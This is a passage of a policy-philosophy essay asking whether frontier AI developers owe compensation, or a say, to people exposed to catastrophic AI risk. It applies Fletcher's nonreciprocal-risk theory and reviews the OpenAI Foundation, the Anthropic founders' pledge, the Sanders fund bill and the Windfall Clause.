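One of Fletcher's cases concerns an English landowner whose new reservoir burst into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded the coal mine next door. The landowner had to pay. Fletcher thinks the result should have been different in textile country, where reservoirs were common and neighbours put each other at similar risk. Like those neighbours, the heads of rival AI companies endanger one another to roughly the same degree, so they have no good claim against one another. The girl in Azerbaijan does not endanger them in return, so by Fletcher's reasoning she does have a claim.

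Fletcher contrasts this with a test of reasonableness, under which people injured by an activity get nothing if its benefits to society outweigh its harms. Many people would defend AI development this way. Fletcher points to a case in which a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm. The court agreed that leaving would have been foolhardy, but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. Even if AI's benefits justify letting developers take the risk, the developers could still owe compensation to the people they endanger.

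Fletcher would require compensation only once someone is injured, which is useless after extinction. But his reasoning supports earlier payment. He thinks everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk, and that compensation substitutes for this security when society lets someone take it away. A person living under a flight path loses that security before any plane crashes.

A developer might also argue that the race left it no choice. Fletcher accepts compulsion as an excuse, as when a New York cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman and the cab went on towards pedestrians. A company that fears a rival will reach superintelligence first is under much less pressure than the driver was, and it chose to enter the race. Fletcher also holds that the victim's right survives when the person who created the risk is excused, and he suggests that such victims might come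 first in a social insurance scheme. So even if the developers had a valid excuse, the girl could still have a claim on a public fund.

By this standard the founders have the weakest claims, because they impose far more risk than they bear. Senior staff have claims almost as weak, because they know the danger better than almost anybody, could work elsewhere, and receive pay and shares for staying, like the whalers who signed on for a share of the catch. A receptionist at the same company adds very little to the risk, and a safety researcher may even reduce it, unless the research mainly gives the company the confidence to build faster. The children of all these people have done nothing to weaken their own claims.

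### Chatbots, index funds and votes

Hundreds of millions of people have a looser connection to the industry, through a chatbot account or a pension invested in the stock market. If either counted as consent to the risk, much of the population of rich countries would no longer be owed compensation.

Using a chatbot is poor evidence of consent to catastrophic AI risk. A plane passenger accepts some risk of a crash and could avoid it by staying at home, but closing a chatbot account does not change a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Many users have never heard of the risk, and some use the software because their employer requires it. In Fletcher's account of driving, drivers accept the ordinary risks they impose on each other, but not the extra danger from a careless driver. A chatbot user may similarly accept the risk of a wrong answer without accepting any chance of human extinction.

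Widespread use of chatbots does not make the risk reciprocal for people who don't use them. Fletcher asks whether a whole community must dust its crops with chemicals before the risk becomes reciprocal, or whether half is enough, and he finds no precise answer. The girl in Azerbaijan does not use chatbots, so the risk to her would not be reciprocal even if half of humanity did.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) rejects Fletcher's theory and argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The girl could not avoid the risk and gets nothing from the activity. The user could not avoid the risk either but does get a useful service, which may be a reason to compensate the user somewhat less.

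Shareholders are harder to judge, because even small holdings can look significant when the danger falls on everyone. Suppose the frontier companies are together worth $8 trillion, or $1,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people. If owners share responsibility in proportion to their holdings, a person with $1,000 of these shares imposes about as much risk on others as each person would if ownership were equal. A saver with $50,000 in an index fund, a tenth of it invested in these companies, holds $5,000 of their shares and imposes five times as much risk.

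The saver can fairly say that selling the shares would change nothing, because somebody else would buy them. Developers make the same argument about their rivals, but it fails for them because it would leave Millbrook unpaid no matter how many tanks stood beside it. The argument is somewhat better at defending the saver against blame, since the saver may not know what the fund holds and may have no other pension on offer, but it is a bad reason for the saver to keep the whole profit.

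Fletcher separates the question of who has a right to payment from the question of who should pay, which suggests a way to avoid this problem. Suppose the companies have to pay out $800 billion, shared equally among everyone on earth, and shareholders bear the whole cost. Each person receives $100. The saver with $5,000 of shares also loses $500 of their value, ending up $400 worse off. A person with $1,000 of shares breaks even, and the girl in Azerbaijan keeps her $100. Nobody has to investigate who consented or who is complicit, because owners contribute in proportion to what they own. If the companies raise prices to cover the bill, paying users contribute in proportion to what they spend.

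Voters are different because they neither pay for their influence nor profit from it. An American voter can help elect a government that regulates AI companies. But many Americans vote for candidates who lose, children cannot vote, and people in China cannot vote their government out. It would be unfair to reduce a person's compensation because most of their neighbours chose badly. Still, American voters have some say over what the companies may do, unlike the girl in Azerbaijan.

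### A say as well as money

Many political philosophers think that people affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) survey the arguments for and against this idea and find that much of its appeal comes from its simplicity. If the principle is right, sending the girl a cheque settles only part of what people owe her, because she should also have had some influence over whether anyone took the risk.

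A common alternative to the principle gives a vote to everyone who has to obey a law, which excludes people the law affects but doesn't bind. In Robert Goodin's example, a fishing quota binds only the country's own fishermen but also affects foreigners who fish the same waters. American rules on AI similarly bind companies in California and affect people everywhere.

Goodin's own version of the principle is very broad. If the US government allows a dangerous training run, the girl might die, but if it refuses, she is no worse off. A rule that gave votes only to people the decision actually affects would therefore make her right to vote depend on the result. To avoid this circularity, Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He concludes that ideally everybody in the world should have a vote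 on everything. He argues that including people with nothing at stake does little harm, because their votes would be random and cancel out.

This argument fits catastrophic AI risk better than most of the decisions it covers. Extinction would kill everyone in both Norway and Azerbaijan, whereas a critic can reasonably doubt that a Norwegian needs a vote on parking in Baku. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses whether people with more at stake should have more votes. If they should, votes would be allocated by exposure, as payments are. In the example above, a person in the poor country would have almost the same voting weight as a person in the rich one when extinction accounts for most of the risk, and more than twice as much when the pandemic does.

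Some people think instead that democracy begins with an existing community, which owes a vote only to its members. Goodin objects that, on this view, a community could exclude women or the working class and be just as democratic. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should deliberate on how AI systems use data, what goals they have and how people can seek redress. Its examples include loans and university admissions, which a national parliament can regulate, but no parliament represents everyone a superintelligence might kill.

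The main practical objection to giving the world a say is that no suitable institution exists. The United Nations General Assembly gives votes to governments, many of which do not answer to their own people, and it has no power to license or forbid a training run. Creating a world government would be difficult and possibly dangerous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* explains that critics dispute whether one is feasible, desirable or even necessary. Goodin concedes that a worldwide vote may be politically impossible, and that pursuing one may be morally undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

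Even a working world parliament could not consent on the girl's behalf. A majority vote would give her a say, but she might be on the losing side. Real consent would require all 8 billion people to agree, so any one of them could stop the project. The same rule would ground every aircraft that flies over a house. Fletcher avoids this by giving people a right to compensation for unequal risks, but not a right to forbid every activity that creates one. That is sensible for aircraft but less convincing for a project that might kill everyone, where a majority against it ought to count for a great deal.

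Money is therefore a substitute for giving people a say, which nobody currently knows how to do. Goodin himself argues similarly in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). According to a reader's summary (2021), he suggests that since a worldwide vote is out of reach, international law could require compensation for outsiders whose interests a decision affects.

Payment is a poor substitute for consent if the developers decide how much to pay. In an ordinary injury case, the injured person can argue for a higher sum before a judge who does not work for the defendant. People exposed to AI risk could have at least that much influence without a world government, for example if an independent body set the payments and heard objections from the countries where they live. Even then, accepting a payment would not prove consent, because the girl in Azerbaijan would be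 in just as much danger if she refused the $100.

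## Who would receive the profits and the pledged money

No company or government has offered the girl in Azerbaijan any money. The profits from frontier AI will go to shareholders and, through taxes, mostly to the governments of the countries where the developers are based. Companies, founders and politicians have promised to pass on some of the gains. These promises nominally total hundreds of billions of dollars, but most of the money depends on share prices, and very little of it has a named recipient.

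### Who owns the developers

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion expected earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). AI shares had fallen sharply that autumn. Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82 a few days after the listing and above $110 a week later.

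OpenAI is still private, while Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years. In September, OpenAI sought to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut the target valuation to $1.25 trillion and moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

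These valuations limit what the companies could pay anyone. A trillion dollars shared among everyone on Earth comes to almost $122 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a world government seized all of Anthropic, valued at its listing price, and divided it equally, each person would get a single payment of about $183.

Suppose Anthropic pays out $100 in dividends. Amazon would receive about $14.70 and Google $13.70, based on the projections in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The seven founders would get about $9.30, judging by the value of their shares at the listing. Another $5 would go to a charitable fund that Anthropic plans to set up. The remaining $57 or so would go to other investors, staff and members of the public who have bought shares. Amazon and Google are also listed companies, so part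 of their money ends up with pension savers, some outside the United States. The girl's family would receive some of the money only if they owned shares.

Control of Anthropic is separate from the right to its profits. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors, but neither receives dividends from these powers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, also explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which means it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct".

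The girl in Azerbaijan is plausibly one of the materially affected people whose interests the directors must consider. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so she can't take the directors to court if they do it poorly.

OpenAI's largest charitable owner is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. It holds roughly 26%, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a local news brief. So about a quarter of OpenAI's future dividends would go to a charity, a much larger share than at any other frontier developer. Most of the rest would go to big American technology companies, investment funds and staff. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others took part in the $122 billion share sale of March 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

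### Where the profits are taxed

There is little profit to tax so far. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion, but EconoTimes reported operating losses at both, with OpenAI's 24 times the size of Anthropic's. Companies can set past losses against later profits, so they will pay less than the headline tax rate even in their first profitable years.

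An AI developer's home country has the first claim on its profits, through taxes. The US federal government takes 21% of a corporation's taxable profit, and states such as California take more. If Anthropic made $100 billion of taxable profit, the federal share would be $21 billion, or about $60 for each American. Congress would spend this money like any other revenue. Taxes on Chinese developers' profits go mainly to China.

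Countries where the customers live get much less. Under the usual tax treaties, a government can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. The United States therefore taxes any profit from a subscription sold in Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan can charge sales tax on the subscription, but its own residents would bear much of that tax. Foreign governments can also tax their residents' gains on AI shares, which mostly helps countries that already have many wealthy investors.

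### The OpenAI Foundation

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced on behalf of OpenAI's board that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to two areas. One is health, including open datasets and funding for scientists. The other is "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to protect society from AI's dangers, much as the cybersecurity industry protects banks and hospitals.

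The Foundation's wealth has grown quickly since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cited the New York Times' finding that this makes it the largest charity in the country. A 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion at OpenAI's latest target valuation, if later share sales have not diluted it.

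The nonprofit's grants are much smaller. They totaled $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, the latter equal to 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of that year. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following 12 months for health research and for the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, notes that the earlier $25 billion commitment had no time frame. Meeting that commitment at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

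The People-First AI Fund, which supports community groups, has the clearest record of where the money has gone. It gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in December 2025, and a second round of $50 million in October 2026 went to 163 organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Some recipients help people claim housing or disability benefits, while others run arts programmes or report local news. They don't have to use any AI product. These are probably good grants, but they all went to American organisations, while the foundation's mission is to make sure that AI "benefits all of humanity".

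The rest of the $1 billion is harder to trace. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The article is an AI-written summary of public information, so the figures need confirmation. If they are right, the Foundation is on course to keep its March promise.

A medical breakthrough could reach people in every country, but whether it would count as repayment depends partly on whether they can get the treatment. The Foundation does not present its funding as something OpenAI owes people for creating a risk. Taylor's reason for funding health is that "everyone can benefit", and the reason for funding resilience is to make AI safer.

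The shares are legally more secure than the spending plan because they already belong to a nonprofit, which must use them for its charitable purposes under the supervision of state attorneys general. But benefiting "all of humanity" is a broad purpose, and it gives no individual a legal claim to the money. The board could spend all of it on American hospitals, or on research into a single disease, and still argue that it was carrying out the mission.

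### The Anthropic founders' 80%

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Because this is a percentage, the amount promised has changed with the company's value.

| Date | Basis for the estimate | Value of the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Forbes' estimate of $3.7 billion per founder | $21 billion |
| October 2026 | Shares at the last private price | $79 billion |
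| 19 November 2026 | Listing price of $83 | $112 billion |
| 1 December 2026 | Share price of $110 | $148 billion |

The last row recalculates the $112 billion at the higher share price. In the week before 1 December, the pledge's value rose by nearly $38 billion because investors valued the company more highly, and it could fall by as much in another week. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) applies the same warning to Anthropic's other charitable plans, which include the new fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations at up to three to one.

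Anthropic told investors that the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledge has no deadline, and nothing triggers payment. The founders have not specified when or where the money will go (Focal News, *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity*, 2026).

The stated reason for the pledge is inequality. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quotes the letter announcing it, in which Amodei warned that concentrated wealth could "break society" and argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem. Amodei had given 25% odds of disaster the year before, but the letter bases the pledge on the duties of the rich rather than on what the founders owe the people they endanger. Its argument would apply equally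 to someone who made a fortune in a harmless industry.

Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes nonprofits already preparing and hoping for gifts to causes from global health to animal welfare, though many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The philosopher Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

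Giving the money to the world's nearly 700 million extremely poor people may well be the best use of it. Split among them, $112 billion would come to $160 each, which is a lot to somebody living on a couple of dollars a day. Split among all 8.2 billion people at risk, it would come to less than $14 each. A donor trying to do the most good would choose the poor, leaving about 7.5 billion other people with nothing for the risk they bear. Gifts to animal welfare, whatever their merits, would give no money to any of the people at risk.

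Anthropic's separate plan to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund would add about $75 billion at the listing price. Together with the founders' pledge, that commits an eighth of the company to good causes. Pollard also cites an estimate that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year, or $4.50 for each person on Earth, to the amount people intend to give away. That would be an enormous change for charities, and Olson (2026) also expects one in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

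### A public stake, for Americans

Several politicians and OpenAI have proposed giving the public a share of AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The most detailed proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A company would owe the tax once its annual AI sales reached $200 million. Firms such as Google that also run other businesses would have to split off their AI business so that the public could own half of it.

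*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value from share prices in June. A 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people in the United States. Sanders hopes that growth would later pay for health care, education and housing too. The fund would start with about $20,600 per American, while Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026).

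The dividend would be hard to fund. Munis (2026) observes in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that many of the companies make no profit, and companies without profits seldom pay dividends. The fund would then have to find buyers for $350 billion of shares every year, more than three and a half times the $93.5 billion that Anthropic sold in its record listing. Sanders replies that the public can't lose because it would get the shares for nothing. That is true, but a fall in share prices would still shrink the cheques.

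Sanders's main reasons are threats to jobs, privacy and mental health, and the argument that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". This is a version of the tree of knowledge argument, and it seems to give the rest of humanity a claim too. The bill would pay the dividend only within the US, to about one in 24 of the people exposed to AI risk. Divided among everyone in the world, the $350 billion would come to about $43 each.

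The bill addresses AI's dangers more through shareholder votes than through money. A seven-member commission would use the public's shares to block harmful decisions, and Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. The commission's votes could also protect people in Azerbaijan, although they would have no say in them. But the commission would be in an awkward position, because delaying a profitable but dangerous system could cut the next year's dividend for every voter in the country.

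Unlike any company's pledge, the bill would be binding if Congress passed it. But Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Munis considers it unlikely to become law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he agrees the public should own part of AI companies but cannot support a 50% stake.

In April, OpenAI had suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen", including people with no investments, a stake in growth from AI. Newsday (2026) quotes the proposal alongside Amodei's remark that taxes on relevant companies could finance a universal basic income. OpenAI did not commit any of its own shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to improve or challenge them. The stated aim is to share prosperity, but the fund would exist only if a government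 created it.

President Trump has also taken up the idea. In June 2026 he announced a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public" and promised that the public would become "very rich". The White House has not said how large the stake would be or what it would pay for. According to Munis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares towards Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children.

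Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* summarizes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance favors "pre-distribution", where ordinary people take part in the bargaining, over sending people cash. He argues that handouts make the poor subservient to the rich. He worries about inequality, which he blames for the rise of fascism and communism after the industrial revolution. His remarks don't commit the government to pay anyone, but it has bought into Intel, US Steel and other companies, so taking a stake in an AI developer would be consistent with what it has already done.

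Zuckerman suspects that a public fund might mainly protect the companies from regulation and competition. This suspicion has some merit, because a government that owns a large part of an AI company can lose money from strict safety rules, and voters who receive a dividend may start to object to those rules as well. The regulator would then have a financial reason to accept more risk on behalf of people outside the country.

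### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different kind of promise, in which a company would sign a contract, well before it made a fortune from AI, to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Flynn and Allan Dafoe, who both co-wrote the paper, also helped write the argument about the girl in Azerbaijan.

The clause works like an income tax with rising rates, except that the brackets depend on the size of the world economy. Each year, the company owes nothing on profit below 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. The rate rises with each bracket above that. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when they assume gross world product will be $268 trillion.

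| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company keeps more than 90% of its profit, and the donation is worth about $60 for each person alive today (in 2010 dollars). Most of the money comes from the 20% bracket, which very few companies could ever reach. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would start at $120 billion of annual profit, and a company with $1.2 trillion in profit would owe only about $11 billion, or $1.30 per person. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing, because even their revenue is below the threshold.

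These high thresholds are meant to make signing cheap. For a company that in 2019 saw a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million in 2010 dollars, after discounting the future payments. That is some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that American corporate law allows this, because courts judge a commitment by its likely cost when directors make it. Similarly, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was small, and he later made over $5 billion from them.

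But the expected cost of signing rises as success gets closer. With a 20% chance of success instead of 1%, the same calculation gives an expected cost of $13 billion, and more if the profits would come sooner. A company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars has much more to lose by signing than a 2019 start-up had. No frontier developer has announced signing a Windfall Clause.

The money would "benefit humanity broadly", with special attention to harms caused by the AI that produced it. O'Keefe and colleagues give four main motives: helping people who lose their jobs, reducing inequality, keeping society stable, and strengthening the norm that companies should develop AI for good. In their conclusion they add that huge profits for a few would be undesirable partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk". This reason comes closer to treating the money as compensation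 than anything in the other pledges.

Under the Windfall Clause, the size of a company's payment depends on its profit, so a reckless company and a careful one with equal earnings would owe the same. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would get the money, but they want the distributors to consider how much good it does, whether people see the spending as fair, and whether developers feel comfortable with it. A distributor could reasonably spend everything on retraining American workers. However, the clause can pay people in other countries more easily than a national tax can.

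### Money for people outside the home countries

None of these pledges sets aside a fixed sum for people outside the United States. People elsewhere might benefit from the OpenAI Foundation's health research or the Anthropic founders' donations, but so far that depends on what the donors choose to fund.

The main international proposal is a United Nations global fund for AI. The 2024 review that counted the countries left out of AI governance also recommended this fund, which would help poorer countries get the computing power, data and training to build and use AI themselves. Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked for $3 billion in voluntary contributions, less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world. A country would qualify because it lacks computers and engineers, not because its people are in danger, and a village without electricity might get very little from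 the fund.

### Whether such promises are kept

The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires say they will donate most of their wealth. Fore reports that critics complain most signatories have not yet followed through. Many of them have not broken the promise, because they may leave the money in their wills. But donations made that late may not help people who need the money before a catastrophe. A founder who plans to give everything away at 80 has not promised to give anything in the decades before then, when the risk may be greatest.

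OpenAI's nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, when the company set up its profit-making arm. That year OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The cap would have mattered most if AI produced the vast fortunes that the Windfall Clause was designed for. In its 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares before any investor had reached the cap. In return, the Foundation got a stake that is now worth a great deal, so it is hard to say whether humanity lost by the exchange. But the exchange does show that a company can renegotiate such a promise without asking the people it was supposed to benefit.

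OpenAI has kept its smaller promises fairly well. It launched the $50 million People-First AI Fund in 2025, awarded $40.5 million by December, and then paid for a second round. That promise had a sum, a purpose and a short timetable, so outsiders could check it. Nobody can tell yet whether the $25 billion is late, because OpenAI has no deadline for spending it.

The table shows whether each pledge or proposal meets the two conditions that matter for compensation. Several mention risk, but none pays people for being exposed to it.

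| Pledge or proposal | Main stated reason | Does it name AI risk as a reason? | Who would receive the money | Paid because they are exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Better health; resilience to AI; effects on jobs and mental health | Yes, as a danger to reduce | Researchers and nonprofits; all community grants so far are American | No |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | Inequality | No | Causes the founders choose | No |
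| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Sharing growth | No | "Every citizen" | No |
| Sanders bill | Job loss, privacy, mental health, shared knowledge | Partly, as a reason for public control | Everyone in the United States | No |
| Trump administration's public stake | Giving something back; inequality | No | The American public | No |
| Windfall Clause | Job loss, inequality, social stability, better norms | Yes, humanity "will have borne the risk" | Humanity broadly, as the distributors decide | No |
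| UN fund for AI | Poorer countries' lack of computing power and skills | No | Developing countries | No |

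## Whether cures, cheap AI and safety work can count as repayment

A defender of the developers could object that pledges are only a small part of what the public gets from AI. Most of an invention's value usually goes to the people who use it, such as a patient who gets a better diagnosis or a shopper who pays less because a factory's costs have fallen. If this holds for AI, the industry is already repaying the people it endangers with more than any charity could give them.

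### How much of an invention's value reaches other people

Economists have evidence for the first part of this reply. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated the profits firms make by keeping some of the return on their innovations. He concluded that American producers kept only a minuscule fraction of what technological progress was worth to society between 1948 and 2001. A 2004 version put their share at about 2.2%. Competitors copy a new product or improve on it, prices fall, and customers get nearly all of the gain.

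At that rate, for every dollar innovators earn, everybody else gains about $44. Suppose again that the frontier companies are together worth $8 trillion, or $1,000 for each person on Earth, and that this is today's value of their future profits from innovation. Other people's gains would then average about $44,000 each. The villagers of Millbrook wanted $2,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, or $20,000 for a 1% chance at the same rate. On these figures, AI could make up for a risk of slightly over 2% to the average person, even without any donations.

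This estimate probably favors the developers. Part of a company's share price reflects the ordinary return on investors' money, not innovation. AI companies may also keep more than 2.2%, because few rivals can afford to build a frontier system. But Anthropic and OpenAI still operate at a loss, so for now their investors pay for some of what users enjoy. A bigger weakness is that $44,000 is an average. Nordhaus studied the American economy as a whole, and his result doesn't show which of the world's consumers would benefit from AI.

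### Who uses AI

The benefits of AI reach people outside the United States, where most of the frontier companies are based. Microsoft regularly estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code. The figure reached 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. That is roughly a billion people, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, while the United States had reached only 31.3% in the first quarter and ranked 21st, according to Microsoft (2026).

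AI tools spread much more easily to some countries than to others. Thailand's adoption rate was 13.4%, according to the news site RYT9 (2026), and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found rates below 10% in some of the least developed countries. The table compares the "Global North", broadly the rich industrial countries, with the "Global South", which covers most of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

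| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate compared with South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 times |

The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) emphasises that the gap in AI use between North and South is growing in percentage points. The ratio between their rates has barely moved, though, and use grew by about 5% in both in the second quarter. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present rate.

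Microsoft blames the gap on poor access to electricity and the internet and on a lack of digital skills. It estimated in 2025 that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI. Language matters too, since countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, have lower rates of AI use than expected for their income and internet access.

These figures are estimates from activity on more than a billion Windows devices, which Microsoft adjusts to cover other devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The estimates depend heavily on that adjustment in countries where people mostly go online by phone. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks where people use the company's Claude models, found an even wider divide in September 2025. Singapore's use was 4.6 times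 what its working-age population would predict, while India's was about a quarter of the predicted level and Nigeria's a fifth. But the index covers only one company's product, and its users are unlikely to be typical.

AI use is also only a rough measure of benefit. People in the Global South more often use AI to learn and build skills, while people in the Global North more often use it for shopping, looking things up and getting feedback, so each user in the South may gain more. People who don't use a chatbot can still benefit if their local nurse does. Even so, more than four-fifths of working-age people don't use AI, though all of them would die in a human extinction.

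### Charging for the harm and ignoring the good

Benefits to users affect how much developers should have to pay, even if those users are not the people with the strongest claims. In a caveat to their Risk Compensation Principle, Bostrom and colleagues warn that if innovators have to bear the costs they impose on others but get no credit for the benefits, they may have worse incentives than if policymakers ignored both.

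Suppose a project would earn its developer $1 million and give users benefits worth $44 million. It would also endanger strangers, who would want $2 million to accept the risk. If the developer has to pay the strangers and gets no credit for the users' benefits, it would lose $1 million by going ahead, so it cancels the project. The world misses out on a net gain of $43 million. Without the charge, the developer would have gone ahead.

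The warning applies only when a project does more good than harm. If users gained only $500,000, the project would leave the world worse off, and charging for the harm alone would rightly stop it. Frontier AI could be either kind of project. On the earlier figures, it is worth about $45,000 per person, including profits. At Millbrook's price, a 1% risk of death costs $20,000 per person, so stopping the work would be a mistake, but a 5% risk costs $100,000, so stopping it would leave the world better off.

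Where the warning applies, it concerns incentives and does not weaken the strangers' claim. A government could collect the $2 million for them and give the developer a grant for the good it does users, as governments already subsidise research. The developer could also raise its prices by $1 million in total and leave users $43 million better off. Cancelling the strangers' payment because users benefit would be the same mistake as counting the Highfield clinic as a payment to Millbrook.

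### What a benefit has to do to count

Suppose the Millbrook factory makes a heart medicine. Anna, who lives in the village, pays $500 a year for it and would have paid up to $3,000. Her gain of $2,500 is more than the $2,000 she wanted for living beside the tank. Strictly speaking, the factory hasn't compensated her, because it sells her the medicine to make money, not because of the danger. But she is better off than she would be without the factory, so it has little left to compensate her for.

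Anna's neighbour Ben has a healthy heart, so he gets nothing from the medicine, and her gain does nothing for him. If the factory charged Anna $2,900, she would gain only $100 and would still have a claim to the other $1,900. If a factory far from any village sold the same medicine at the same price, she could have had it without the tank, so she would have a claim to the full $2,000.

A benefit therefore offsets a risk only if it reaches the person who bears the risk, is worth more to that person than they pay for it, and would not have come anyway. A benefit that meets these conditions but is smaller than the loss repays only part of it.

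The hardest of these conditions to judge for AI is whether a benefit would have come anyway. As with the danger, the right comparison is with a world where nobody builds the dangerous systems, and only benefits that world would lack can make up for the extra danger. It would still have plenty of AI. A program that only predicts protein shapes can't take over a power grid, so it could still be built, and today's chatbots would keep working if nobody trained a more powerful successor.

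Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation in *Theories of Compensation* (1989). One gives people the means to pursue the same goals as before, as a hearing aid does for a musician who has gone partly deaf. The other offers a different satisfaction, such as a long holiday, meant to leave them as well off as before. He prefers the first, because people build their lives around particular goals and a holiday doesn't help the musician play. By this standard, a longer life is a better response to a risk of death than a free chatbot, even if both are worth the same in money. Protection from some other danger is better still, because it restores the safety that was lost.

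The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more lenient test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to have others put you at risk, but a society that enforced this right strictly would have to ban cars. He therefore allows a person's exposure to a risk if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Each risk doesn't have to be matched with a benefit from the same source. For example, you let others drive past your house, and in return you may drive past theirs.

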